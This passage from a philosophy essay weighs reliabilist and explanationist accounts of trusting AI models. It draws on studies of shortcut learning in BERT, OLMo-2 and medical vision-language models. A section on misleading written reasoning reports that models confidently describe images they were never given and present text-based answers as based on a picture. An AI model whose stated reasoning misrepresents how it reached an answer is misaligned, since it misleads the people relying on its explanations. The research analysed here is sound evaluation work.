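HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis repeats either an unbroken run of words from the premise or one of its complete clauses or phrases. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

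| BERT's training data | MultiNLI test | HANS: shared words | HANS: unbroken run | HANS: complete clause or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| MultiNLI and 30,000 pairs like those in HANS | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The difficulty of the sentences probably doesn't explain the models' errors. Online workers did find them harder than MultiNLI, scoring 76% compared with 92%, but they were about equally accurate whether the shortcut was right or wrong (75% and 77%). Three people trained in linguistics averaged 97%.

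The second row of the table makes it likely that the fault lay in the training data rather than in a limit on what BERT could learn, but it doesn't show that BERT had learned the grammar. In another run, McCoy and colleagues kept the added passive sentences whose correct answer was not "entailment" but omitted those whose correct answer was. BERT's accuracy on the omitted kind fell from 100% to 0%. It had probably replaced the old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise never implies anything.

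BERT supports the argument against reliabilism better than most of the medical models do. It scored well on a large held-out test, and the score didn't reveal the shortcut because pairs like the one about the doctor were rare. A reliabilist could answer that if such pairs are just as rare wherever people use the model, 84% accurately measures its reliability.

### Sentence patterns

The models in these experiments were each trained for a single task, but the large language models most people now use answer all kinds of questions. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models can come to rely on a question's grammatical pattern instead of its meaning.

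Researchers further trained OLMo-2, a family of open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, always appeared in its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The largest model then completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual wording. It still scored 93% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern. When they kept the facts but used a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact, it scored 40%, so the pattern affected its score more than the meaning did.

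The paper's most striking example is not typical of its controlled results. The nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?" and got the answer "France". But when the researchers filled the usual patterns with random words, the instruction-following versions of OLMo-2 they had trained on these facts scored only 13% to 24%.

The evidence about commercial models is weaker. In a sentiment-labelling task, GPT-4o's accuracy on reworded questions fell from 69% in familiar patterns to 36% in unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 100% to 44%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the patterns. They also counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, so part of the drop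 comes from how they sorted the questions. They tested no models that reason at length before answering.

### Medical questions without the picture

Multimodal models accept images as well as text. One way to check whether such a model uses an image to answer a question is to ask the question without the image.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions published in two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions and only from 87% to 83% on the *JAMA* questions. The questions describe the patient, and a good doctor might often work out the diagnosis from the description, so these scores alone don't show that the model is doing anything wrong. The researchers therefore picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing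 would give a score of 20% on these.

| Model | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 37% |
| o3 | 62% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 59% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 3% |

GPT-4o scored so low because it usually declined to answer, which was the right thing to do. GPT-5 beat guessing by 18 points without the image and gained about 28 more with it. It was exploiting something in the text, but most of its success on these questions depended on the image.

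GPT-5 seems to have relied partly on the wrong options. Gu and colleagues replaced them one by one with options from unrelated questions. This made the questions easier with the image, and GPT-5's score rose from 66% to 91%. Without the image, its score fell to 20%, the level of guessing. The original wrong options had either hinted at the right one or allowed the model to recognise a question from its training data. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists many such hints, including a correct option that is longer or more specific than the others, and wrong options that contain words like "always" and "never".

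In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and they concluded that the models depend on memorised links between images and answers. However, a model that ignored the images would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used the new image in many cases. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

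### Removing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 68 text-only questions from a standard medical test and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are built to reason at length before answering, lost 9 and 16 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned through the medicine would have scored the same on both versions. This seems too strict, because the original version only requires finding the most plausible option, while the altered version requires being confident that every listed diagnosis or treatment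 is wrong. Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects the harder task.

Newer models have not obviously overcome the problem. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) added "None of the above" as an option to 70 case descriptions, and it was the right answer in 18. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18, and most of the other models, including GPT-6 Sol, never did. Laya chose it in 9, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where a listed diagnosis was correct. Eighteen cases are too few to establish that a model can't detect when the correct diagnosis is missing, but they suggest a strong tendency to choose a listed diagnosis anyway.

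### Do the newest models still do it?

In *Mirage*, the main successor to Gu's work on withheld images, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six sets of questions about images or videos. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy.

That percentage overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with the images and 50% by guessing without them keeps two thirds of its accuracy. The raw scores are more informative. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 62% with the images and 44% without them, while guessing would score about 20%.

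Asadi and colleagues also repeated, on a larger scale, what Gururangan's team had done with hypotheses. They trained a small language model that could not process images on the text of hundreds of thousands of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the answers can be predicted from the text of the questions, but weaker evidence about how the leading models answer them, since those models had not been trained specifically on that collection.

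How well a model answers questions from the text alone probably also depends on the model. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) reports that models with 7 billion parameters could answer very little from the text alone in four collections of medical questions. Asadi and colleagues had found one of these collections easy to answer without images. A larger model may have learned more about medicine and about how people write questions.

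In the most recent study, *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) tested nine models at the end of October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Gurram kept the image but used software to paint over the tumour, polyp or other abnormality, then asked a question such as "Is there a polyp?" The models still reported the abnormality in 41% to 62% of the altered images.

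Many of those answers may have been reasonable. Two trainee doctors, who did not know which images had been altered, reported an abnormality in 55% of their readings of the altered ones, so the software had often left signs of disease behind. The result is more convincing for colon images, where the doctors' readings indicated that the polyps were gone. The leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, while a small model that Gurram had trained on altered images reported 1%.

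As a control, Gurram erased a patch of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the abnormality intact. The models were 27 to 47 percentage points more likely to deny the abnormality, or to refer the case to a doctor, when the abnormality was erased than when the other patch was. The difference would have been about zero for a model that ignored the image. The newest models therefore do use the image, but a question that names a disease still seems to make them more likely to report it.

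Gurram's small model did not solve the problem in every case. On X-rays from a new source, it missed all 48 collapsed lungs. The first stage of its training had included only four images of collapsed lungs. After retraining with more patients who had the condition, it found 53 of 100.

### What counts as new data

Zech and colleagues could test their pneumonia networks on images from Indiana because they knew that the training data contained none. Such a test is much harder to set up for a general-purpose model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as performing accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under conditions such as distribution shift. But outsiders can recognise a shift only if they know what the model was trained on, and they often don't, as Shaib and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

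The test questions may have been in the models' training data, in which case the statistical guarantee behind a test score does not hold. Developers train these models on text from the web, and Asadi and colleagues point out that any public test eventually ends up there. They found that just mentioning a test's name raised the models' scores on it.

Researchers can avoid leaks by using questions written after the model's release. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tests open models on the Spanish exam for medical residents, separates the 2025 exam from those of 2018 to 2024 for this reason. The later questions are new, but the examiners may have kept their old habits, as did the workers who wrote hypotheses for new kinds of text. A question can also be old in content but unfamiliar in form, like those that Bedi and colleagues altered. So it makes little sense to call a question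 new without saying in what respect, and researchers can only vary the respects they have thought of.

The guarantee covers only cases from the same source as the test. For a pneumonia detector, that source can be the patients of the hospitals that will use it. But people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and nobody can draw a random sample of everything they will ask.

### When the written reasoning misleads

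An X-ray classifier gives only a label or a score, but a language model can also write out reasons for its answer. These reasons must be faithful, meaning that they correctly describe what the model did, to provide the mechanistic insight that explanationists ask for.

Tests with withheld images show that a model's written reasoning sometimes misstates where its answer came from. Asadi and colleagues asked a range of models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro had to diagnose patients from images that did not exist, its answers often included urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. When a model answered a test question correctly without the picture, the answer must have come from the text or from training, but the written reasoning presented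 it as based on the picture.

Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions models give with an image and those they give without one, so a reader can't tell from a description whether the model had an image. This doesn't prove that models also invent their descriptions when they do have one. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on most kinds of question than when it answered as if it had seen the image. It had apparently been using clues that it did not use when it reasoned openly from the text.

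Asking a model for reasons can also change its answers. On 108 questions from the Spanish exam, Gemma-3-27B scored 77% when it only had to name an option and 62% when it also had to give a reason for each one. Three other models lost 4 or 5 points. The reasons Gemma wrote are therefore a poor guide to how it reached its answers when it only had to name an option. An explanationist who wants to know why a model's answers track the truth has to rely on experiments that change the input or on tools that read the model's internal states, rather than on the reasons the model gives.

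## The reliabilist view: the tests were at fault

A reliabilist can accept the results of every experiment described so far and still hold that reliability is what justifies belief in a model's output. On this view, the pneumonia networks and BERT were less reliable than their scores suggested, and the people who trusted them had misleading evidence. Those people needed better tests, and the cases are no reason to adopt a different theory of justification.

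### Reliability and the evidence for it

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, borrow an example from Goldman about an espresso machine. If a reliable machine has made one good cup and stays in the kitchen, the next cup will probably be good too. A good cup made by luck on a bad machine doesn't make another good cup likely. Tasting the coffee can show whether the machine is reliable, but doesn't make it reliable. A machine might make ten good cups with the filtered water in the shop and bad ones with the hard water in the buyer's kitchen. The ten cups would be misleading evidence, and the machine would be unreliable in that kitchen even before anyone tried it there.

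Durán and Formanek were writing about computer simulations, programs that imitate processes such as the spread of an epidemic. They argued that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is in fact reliable, even though it runs through far too many steps for anyone to check. When Durán extended the theory to machine learning, he added that reliability is a propensity and not just a track record. It concerns how often an algorithm would be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet.

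A test score records how well a model did on past cases. The pneumonia network trained on pooled data did much better on the pooled test than within either hospital, so from the first day, a doctor at either one would have been using a weaker network than the score suggested. A model that fails at a new hospital was unreliable there before anyone noticed, so reliabilism already implies that belief in its outputs there was unjustified.

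But the doctor may have had no way of knowing this. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that people can calculate performance scores only once they know the right answers, so nobody has a score for the case at hand when they have to decide. Someone reading a new X-ray has to go by how the network did on others.

### Shortcuts that break and cues that hold

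A critic might argue that a model's reliance on a strange cue is enough to make belief in its outputs unjustified, however reliable the model is. A reliabilist can reply with a dilemma. If the cue stops predicting the right answer under the conditions in which people use the model, the model is unreliable there, and the reliabilist agrees that the beliefs are unjustified. If the cue still predicts the right answer under those conditions, the model keeps being right, and the critic has to explain what is wrong with believing it.

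The COVID-19 networks clearly belong on the first side. A less obvious example is a model that Caruana and colleagues studied, which predicted how likely patients with pneumonia were to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct because hospitals treated them so intensively that few died. But if a hospital had used the ratings to decide who needed care most urgently, patients with asthma might have received less care. Asthma would then no longer have predicted a low risk of death, and the ratings would have become false.

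In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London wrote that such decisions require a patient's risk of death "independent of current medical practice". Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, quote this remark and argue that developers could have remedied the problem by recording that the data reflected the treatment patients were already getting, rather than by making the model more explainable. That record would have shown that the model was unsuitable. A reliabilist can explain this without mentioning wrong reasons, because the model reliably predicted deaths under existing care but not what would happen without it.

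The other side of the dilemma is harder for the critic. Imagine a second classifier, the shape rule, that looks only at the animal and is right 95% of the time in every setting. In a park where 1% of the photographs are conflict cases, the snow rule is right 99% of the time, so a ranger who uses the shape rule there will make five times as many mistakes. The shape rule does better only where more than 5% of the photographs are conflict cases. If the park stays as it is, snow isn't a shortcut there in the strict sense, because it keeps predicting the label under the conditions that matter to the ranger.

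London's argument supports the reliabilist here. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. London describes medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Ratti and Graves's *Explainable machine learning practices* summarises his view as the claim that medical tools need not be interpretable to be trustworthy.

But the comparison with drugs supports less than it seems to. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign the drug at random, which breaks any link between the drug and other influences on recovery, such as the hospital. A difference in outcomes is then good evidence that the drug caused it. An ordinary held-out test doesn't break such links, because if hospital and disease go together in the training data, they usually go together in the test data too. A closer counterpart to the drug trial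 would be a trial in which doctors use the model for a randomly chosen group of patients and not for the rest. Grote and colleagues consider such trials the ideal way to find out whether a model helps doctors decide, though they warn that trials of models raise methodological problems that drug trials don't.

Other philosophers have taken similar positions. According to Grote and colleagues, Krishnan argues in *Against interpretability* (2020) that people can justify using a model without knowing how it works inside, although transparency matters for scientific discovery and public trust. Grote and colleagues doubt that it matters for discovery, because later research determines whether a hypothesis suggested by a model holds up, however the model arrived at it. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), by Durán and Jongsma, applies computational reliabilism to medical AI. Mishra (2021)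 takes the pure reliabilist view that a bad explanation matters only as a sign that the model is unreliable.

A critic can answer the second half of the dilemma in several ways. One is to say that a model relying on a strange cue gives no understanding of the subject. A reliabilist can agree but deny that a person must understand why something is true to be justified in believing it. Another is to say that the model's answers are correct only by luck, but that may be an objection about knowledge rather than justification. The most troublesome answer for the reliabilist is that the ranger could not have known that the cue would hold. The dilemma sorts models by what happens when people use them, but the ranger has to decide whether to rely on the model before seeing how it performs.

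### Durán's stricter version

Durán is the best-known defender of reliabilism about algorithms, but he would probably not accept both halves of the dilemma. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) uses a classifier that relies on a shortcut, the husky classifier, as an example of an algorithm that misrepresents a fact, because it mistakes a husky for a wolf. He does not discuss the wolves that it labels correctly because they are standing on snow. He does consider correct outputs that result from a random fault in a computation, and says that they are not errors and that the fault is largely irrelevant from a reliabilist standpoint. If the same holds for shortcuts, a reliabilist has no objection to the correct wolf labels, provided that the classifier is right often enough.

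His treatment of the face classifier supports the opposite conclusion. Wu and Zhang trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs of people with no criminal convictions and people who were convicted or wanted. They ran two sensible checks. When they assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorised photographs. When they changed the network's design and retrained every layer, its accuracy on the real labels stayed high. Durán still judges it unreliable, because it had no connection to any established theory or evidence about crime.

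Most people will agree with Durán's verdict, but a pure reliabilist would reach it for a different reason. Durán wonders whether the accuracy would survive a larger and more varied set of photographs. If it would not, the classifier is unreliable in the ordinary sense, and the lack of a theory only helps explain why. If it would, his objection is no longer about how often the classifier is right. Support from established theory is good evidence that a cue will keep working, but Durán seems to make it a separate requirement. This moves him some way towards the explanationists, although the theory he asks for is about crime and not about the inner workings of the network.

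### Rare but serious errors

Goldman defined reliability in terms of how often a process makes errors, not how bad they are. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who had helped to start the debate about opaque computation, argued in a 2020 talk that this makes reliabilism unsuitable for neural networks. Suppose a program that identifies suspects from photographs is nearly always right, but once makes an egregious error and picks out an innocent person. One error hardly changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thought that a sufficiently serious one could take away our grounds for calling the program reliable.

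Durán finds the challenge compelling, and his reply depends on whether the error was random or systematic. If it was random, the user was unlucky and can still regard the algorithm as reliable. To find out which it was, the user can run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs in independent runs, it is very unlikely to be random.

Systematic errors need more work, and he offers a different remedy for each of three causes:

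- The evidence for reliability may hold only under certain conditions. A face-recognition program that works well on bare faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. The user should then suspend trust until the masks come off or someone adapts the program, just as a person might stop trusting their eyesight in fog.
- The evidence may be of the wrong kind, as with the face classifier's accuracy. The user must give it up once a better indicator of reliability is available.
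- Something may be missing from the evidence. NarxCare, a program that looks for misuse of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán relies on the scientific community to catch such gaps, through debate and by cross-checking critical cases.

A reviewer objected that repeating a run is not always possible. An Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself soon after launch because its engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, and one speed reading was too large for it to store. Durán answered that this was a case of the wrong indicator, since the software's success on the older rocket did not show that it could handle the new one.

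The reply works better for the mask case than for the snow case. A classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image, so repeating the run would quickly show that the snow rule's mistakes are systematic. But repeating the run helps only after someone has noticed a mistake. Anyone can see that a traveller is wearing a mask, whereas a ranger who doesn't know about the shortcut has no reason to suspend trust in the classifier when it snows. Durán concedes that his conditions will probably not cover every case.

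He also asks whether Humphreys demands more certainty than any theory of justification could provide. This seems right. A single terrible mistake does not make a good doctor unreliable, even if it is a reason to check the next diagnosis. The seriousness of errors can instead raise the level of reliability required. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, and that false positives and false negatives may need separate limits. On that approach, the chest-drain network might be reliable enough for sorting an archive of old X-rays but far from reliable enough for an emergency department.

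### What entitles a user to trust a model

The main objection to the reliabilist view is that if a network can get a high score largely by recognising hospitals, it is unclear what entitles someone who has only the test report to believe that a high-scoring model is reliable.

According to traditional process reliabilism, the user doesn't need to be entitled to that further belief. This answer is consistent and avoids an endless demand for reasons, but it doesn't help the user choose between two networks with the same score.

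Durán and Formanek were dissatisfied with it too, because it cannot explain why scientists take such trouble to check their simulations. They therefore argued that a researcher needs only a simulation that is in fact reliable to be justified in believing its result, but must give reasons for thinking that a method of checking simulations is reliable. They listed four sources of evidence: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements, agreement between differently constructed models, the record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts, which they considered rather weak evidence by itself.

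Shortcuts weaken at least two of these sources. A model that uses a shortcut will pass a comparison with data that contains the same shortcut. Agreement between models is reassuring when they are likely to make different mistakes, as in Durán and Formanek's example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one following individual people and the other following whole populations. But networks trained on the same images may all learn the same shortcut. DeGrave's simpler networks failed on new data just as the more complex ones did, and the face classifier remained accurate after a change of design.

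Another problem is that if each check needs another check to support it, the chain might never end. Durán and Formanek admit that they have no answer to this. Grote and colleagues suspect that computational reliabilism assumes what it is supposed to provide. Past use and expert trust are good evidence in a field where people already know how to use a tool, but new models tend to disrupt established practice.

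For a narrow task, the chain can end at a reasonable point. A hospital can draw a random sample of its own recent patients, have radiologists label the images carefully, and score the network on them. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the score is likely to be from the network's true accuracy on such patients, whatever features the network uses. The hospital must still assume that the labels are right and that its patients and scanners will stay much the same. These assumptions are substantial, but people make similar ones about thermometers and blood tests. The method doesn't extend to general-purpose language models.

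Ratti and Zuchowski propose a fuller answer, modelled on how researchers turn a molecule into a usable drug. The researchers vary the dose, the kind of patient and the outcome they measure until they know the limits within which the drug is useful. A doctor then judges whether a particular patient falls within those limits. A model's developers would likewise record where its data came from, how well the model performs for each group of patients, and what it is for. Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish a model's reliability in its original setting from its reliability in a new one. The record gives a user reason to expect the model to be reliable in a new setting only if that setting is similar to the original.

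Such a record would have exposed some of the documented shortcuts. It would have shown that the positive and negative COVID-19 images came from different collections, and that pneumonia was about 30 times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the NIH ones. They also recommend taking data from several hospitals, so that a model is less likely to learn the peculiarities of one. But pooling can introduce a shortcut if the disease is much more common at one hospital than at another, as it did with the pneumonia network.

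Ratti and Zuchowski also call transparency redundant, because they think records and tests can manage the risks of an opaque model without making it less opaque. One of their own examples makes this hard to accept. In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported that a model could detect cancer from traces of microbes in tissue samples with 95% to 100% accuracy. In 2023 Gihawi and colleagues showed that the result was invalid. Much of the supposedly microbial DNA was probably human, because the databases used to identify microbes contained mislabelled human sequences. One warning sign was that the model's list of microbes included some known only from extreme environments where no humans live. People could notice this only because they knew which microbes the model was using, so they already had some insight into the model. Ratti and Zuchowski themselves include explanation tools among the things that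 can reveal a shortcut. A pure reliabilist can accept such tools as a source of evidence, but then the tools are not redundant.

Most users could not assess a technical record anyway. Schmidt and Blatt observe that users cannot take the outside point of view from which a theorist calls a process reliable, so they need reasons of their own. In their example, a police officer uses a rescue robot that maps radiation. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, and an officer who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe. Knowing it would help the officer form more accurate beliefs from the same map, so Schmidt and Blatt attribute reliability to the person and the machine together. Few officers could test the robot themselves, so they would depend on certifiers, independent institutions that assess such systems and the training of their users.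 Certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, its design choices and the problems its developers foresee. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliabilists cannot avoid transparency altogether.

Certification moves the problem to people better equipped to deal with it. A certifier who had tested the pneumonia network only on pooled images would have approved it. A good certifier would have tested it on each hospital's images separately, but might still have missed that Mount Sinai's two departments used different scanners. A user is therefore entitled to trust a model to the extent that its tests would probably have exposed the failures that matter, and a high score alone is weak evidence of that. This is a real concession to the critics about the evidence for reliability, but it doesn't show that anything other than reliability justifies the belief.

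The critics may have no better way to end the demand for reasons. In his lecture slides *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, Durán lists a regress among his objections to justifying outputs by transparency. Grote and colleagues describe a problem of this kind, in which people who need a second program to explain the first also need a reason to believe that the second is reliable.

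## The explanationist view: accuracy is not enough without insight

Explanationists agree that a high score alone is weak evidence, but they think that even with excellent tests, a user needs insight into why the model is right. Their three main arguments concern the inference from past to future accuracy, the effect of learning that a model uses a shortcut, and the way scientists come to trust their instruments.

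### From past accuracy to future accuracy

Suppose a ranger tests the snow rule and the shape rule on the same photographs, 5% of which are conflict cases, and both score 95%. They score well for different reasons. The snow rule succeeded because most of the wolves stood on snow and most of the dogs didn't, while the shape rule succeeded because wolves and dogs are built differently. One warm winter could leave the wolves on bare ground without changing their anatomy.

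According to the projection argument, a good record supports expecting future accuracy only if one has reason to think that whatever produced the record will persist. A ranger who can't tell whether the model used snow or shape to reach 95% accuracy doesn't know what has to stay the same for it to remain accurate. Explanationists conclude that the ranger needs mechanistic insight.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, defends a version of the first step. He argues that a neural network's record on test data can't justify trust in it by itself, for two reasons. First, training can produce many networks that score equally well in tests but behave very differently in use, and developers can't tell from the score how the one they chose will behave. Second, in many fields unusual cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so a test set can include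 many of them and still miss many others.

The point about unusual cases is weaker than it looks. If the test cases are a random sample of the cases in use, Hoeffding's inequality holds however strange the inputs are, because each answer is either right or wrong. The score therefore already allows for unusual cases. An unusual case might still lead to a disastrous mistake, but that is Humphreys's problem about serious errors. The point about equally good networks is stronger, because it concerns cases from a new source, to which the inequality doesn't apply.

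A reliabilist can explain much of this without requiring insight. Goldman observed that a belief about a population is more justified when it is based on a random or varied sample than on a biased one. He attributed the difference to reliability, since inferences from varied samples lead to fewer errors. A hospital that tests a network on a random sample of its own patients must still assume that conditions will stay much the same, but insight doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. Someone who knows that a network responds to cloudy patches in the lungs must still assume that next year's pneumonia will look like this year's.

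Insight becomes more useful when something changes. In a year a hospital might replace a scanner, hire new technicians and open a new ward, and it can't relabel a thousand images after each change. If its staff know which features the network uses, they know which changes to worry about. A ranger who knows about the snow rule will stop trusting it when a sled-dog race comes to the park, but one who knows only the score has no reason to think the race matters more than a new car park.

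Grote (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He holds that opacity makes it harder for developers to find the features that will fail elsewhere, but that transparency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a model to work in new places. It isn't necessary because developers could in principle train a model on such varied data that it rarely encountered unfamiliar conditions, or remove every misleading feature from the data. Neither approach is likely to work alone in medicine, where privacy rules keep datasets small and there are too many misleading features to remove. Transparency isn't sufficient because developers also need information from outside the model, such as how the patients have changed.

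Grote also objects to London's comparison between models and drugs. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, its results often carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. His example is a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand, because the lighting was poor. This shows that one shouldn't assume a model's results will carry over, but a short trial run would also have revealed the problem, so it doesn't show that the hospital needed insight into the model.

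The projection argument therefore gives people a strong practical reason to look for insight. But it doesn't show that insight justifies belief except by supporting an estimate of reliability, a role pure reliabilists already accept.

### Learning about the shortcut

The argument from defeat begins with a ranger who has trusted the snow rule for a year and then learns how it works. The rule's score has not changed, but the ranger no longer seems justified in believing its next answer of "wolf". Explanationists infer that the justification must have depended on something besides reliability.

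The problem also arises for people. *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat* (Beddor, 2015) describes Consuela, who sees what looks like a red vase. A usually reliable informant tells her that the vase is white and under a red light, but she ignores this and still believes the vase is red. Most people judge that her belief is no longer justified, even though eyesight in good light is still a reliable process.

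Goldman replies with the condition he introduced for Jones, that the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. The ranger does have such a process, a short piece of reasoning from what they have just learned. Reliabilism therefore gives the right verdict without requiring insight from rangers who have learned nothing about the snow.

Goldman counts recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies as available processes, but not gathering new evidence. Without this restriction, almost any belief could lose its justification because some further inquiry would have changed it. With the restriction, a ranger who has only the test report satisfies the condition, even if an afternoon spent photographing huskies on snow would have exposed the shortcut. The ranger's belief may still be unjustified, but only because the detector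 is unreliable.

Beddor argues that Goldman's condition gives the wrong result in two kinds of case. In one, Harry sees a tree and believes that it is there. He can also predict very accurately what the philosopher Peter Unger would have advised people to believe in 1975. Unger would have told him to suspend judgement about the tree, and Harry always follows Unger's advice when he thinks of it, but he isn't thinking of it now. He still has a reliable process available that would have made him give up the belief if he had used it, so the condition implies that the belief is unjustified. That seems wrong, because he has no reason to doubt what he sees.

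In the other case, Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening. Victor, the head of the department, later tells him that budget cuts have ended the search. Clarence hates Victor so much that no amount of reflection would make him believe anything Victor says. No available process would have changed Clarence's mind, so his belief remains justified under Goldman's condition, even though he has an excellent reason to abandon it. The same would be true of a ranger with an incurable hatred of the colleague who explained the snow rule.

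Beddor tentatively suggests that a belief loses its justification when the believer has good enough reason to abandon it. This handles the cases of Harry, Clarence and the ranger. But Goldman wanted to explain justification without relying on notions such as "good reason", so a reliabilist who adopts this account must still define a good reason in other terms. There is no agreed way to do this, which leaves a gap in the theory.

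The gap doesn't help explanationists very much. A piece of information can destroy justification even if one didn't need the opposite information to be justified in the first place. Learning that a witness was drunk is a reason to stop believing the witness's story, but listeners don't have to establish that every witness is sober. The ranger's discovery also seems to matter because of what it implies about reliability. If the ranger knows that only 1% of the photographs in the park are conflict cases and that this won't change, learning that the detector uses snow should make little difference to the ranger's trust in it, except when the animal in the picture looks like a husky.

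Explanationists could improve the argument by starting from what people already know about such models. A radiologist who has read about the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks knows that a network can score highly while relying heavily on a shortcut. That seems to be a reason to doubt any new network that has only a high score in its favor. Duede would disagree, since he thinks the general record of deep learning should count neither for nor against a particular model, partly because nobody knows how many attempts have failed. But the failures of networks built in a similar way from similar data are surely some evidence against a new one. If several bridges of one design have collapsed, engineers should inspect the others even if they don't know the overall failure rate.

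The informed radiologist therefore needs to resolve a doubt that an uninformed colleague may never have had. Mechanistic insight could resolve it, but so could a targeted robustness test or a good result on a random sample of the hospital's own patients.

### How scientists come to trust instruments

Reliabilists often defend opaque models by pointing out that scientists rely on many devices whose workings they couldn't explain. Duede thinks the comparison fails because it conflates two kinds of instrument.

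Some instruments, such as Geiger counters, depend on a physical process. A particle of radiation frees an electron in a gas under high voltage, and that electron frees others, until the charge is large enough to measure. People can trust such an instrument without understanding it. They used mercury thermometers because they had observed that mercury expands with temperature, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone knew about pH. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody then had an adequate account of how lenses bend light. According to Duede, users need good reason to think that a dependable physical process connects the instrument to what it measures, and they need to know the conditions under which it works. Careful experiments can identify those conditions.

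Other instruments carry out a procedure that people have designed. A simulation of a double pendulum, for example, is a long calculation that someone could in principle do by hand. To trust it, people need to know the procedure, the mathematical principles it applies and when those principles hold. A program that guessed the pendulum's position at random would not deserve trust even when it guessed correctly, because nobody could tell which guesses were correct.

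Duede argues that a neural network fits neither description. It is a mathematical function, so no physical law connects its output to the world the way one connects heat to the height of the mercury in a thermometer. It also differs from a simulation because nobody knows what general rules its numbers implement, if any, or when those rules would fail, even though anyone with access to the network can inspect all its numbers and follow the calculation.

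Duede is not a straightforward explanationist. He holds that scientists can be justified in trusting neural networks, and concludes only that the grounds must differ in kind from the grounds for trusting instruments or human experts. He considers experiments on the networks themselves a promising source of such grounds.

His distinction between physical processes and mathematical functions may also be less important than he suggests. A patient's lungs help to cause the X-ray image, and the network's calculation turns that image into an answer, so an unbroken causal chain runs from the lungs to the output. The real difference between a thermometer and the snow rule is in how the cue is linked to what people want to know, because mercury has to expand when it gets warmer but a wolf doesn't have to stand on snow. Early users of thermometers could not have stated the law behind the expansion,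 but they found by experiment that the link held. A reliabilist can recommend the same approach for networks.

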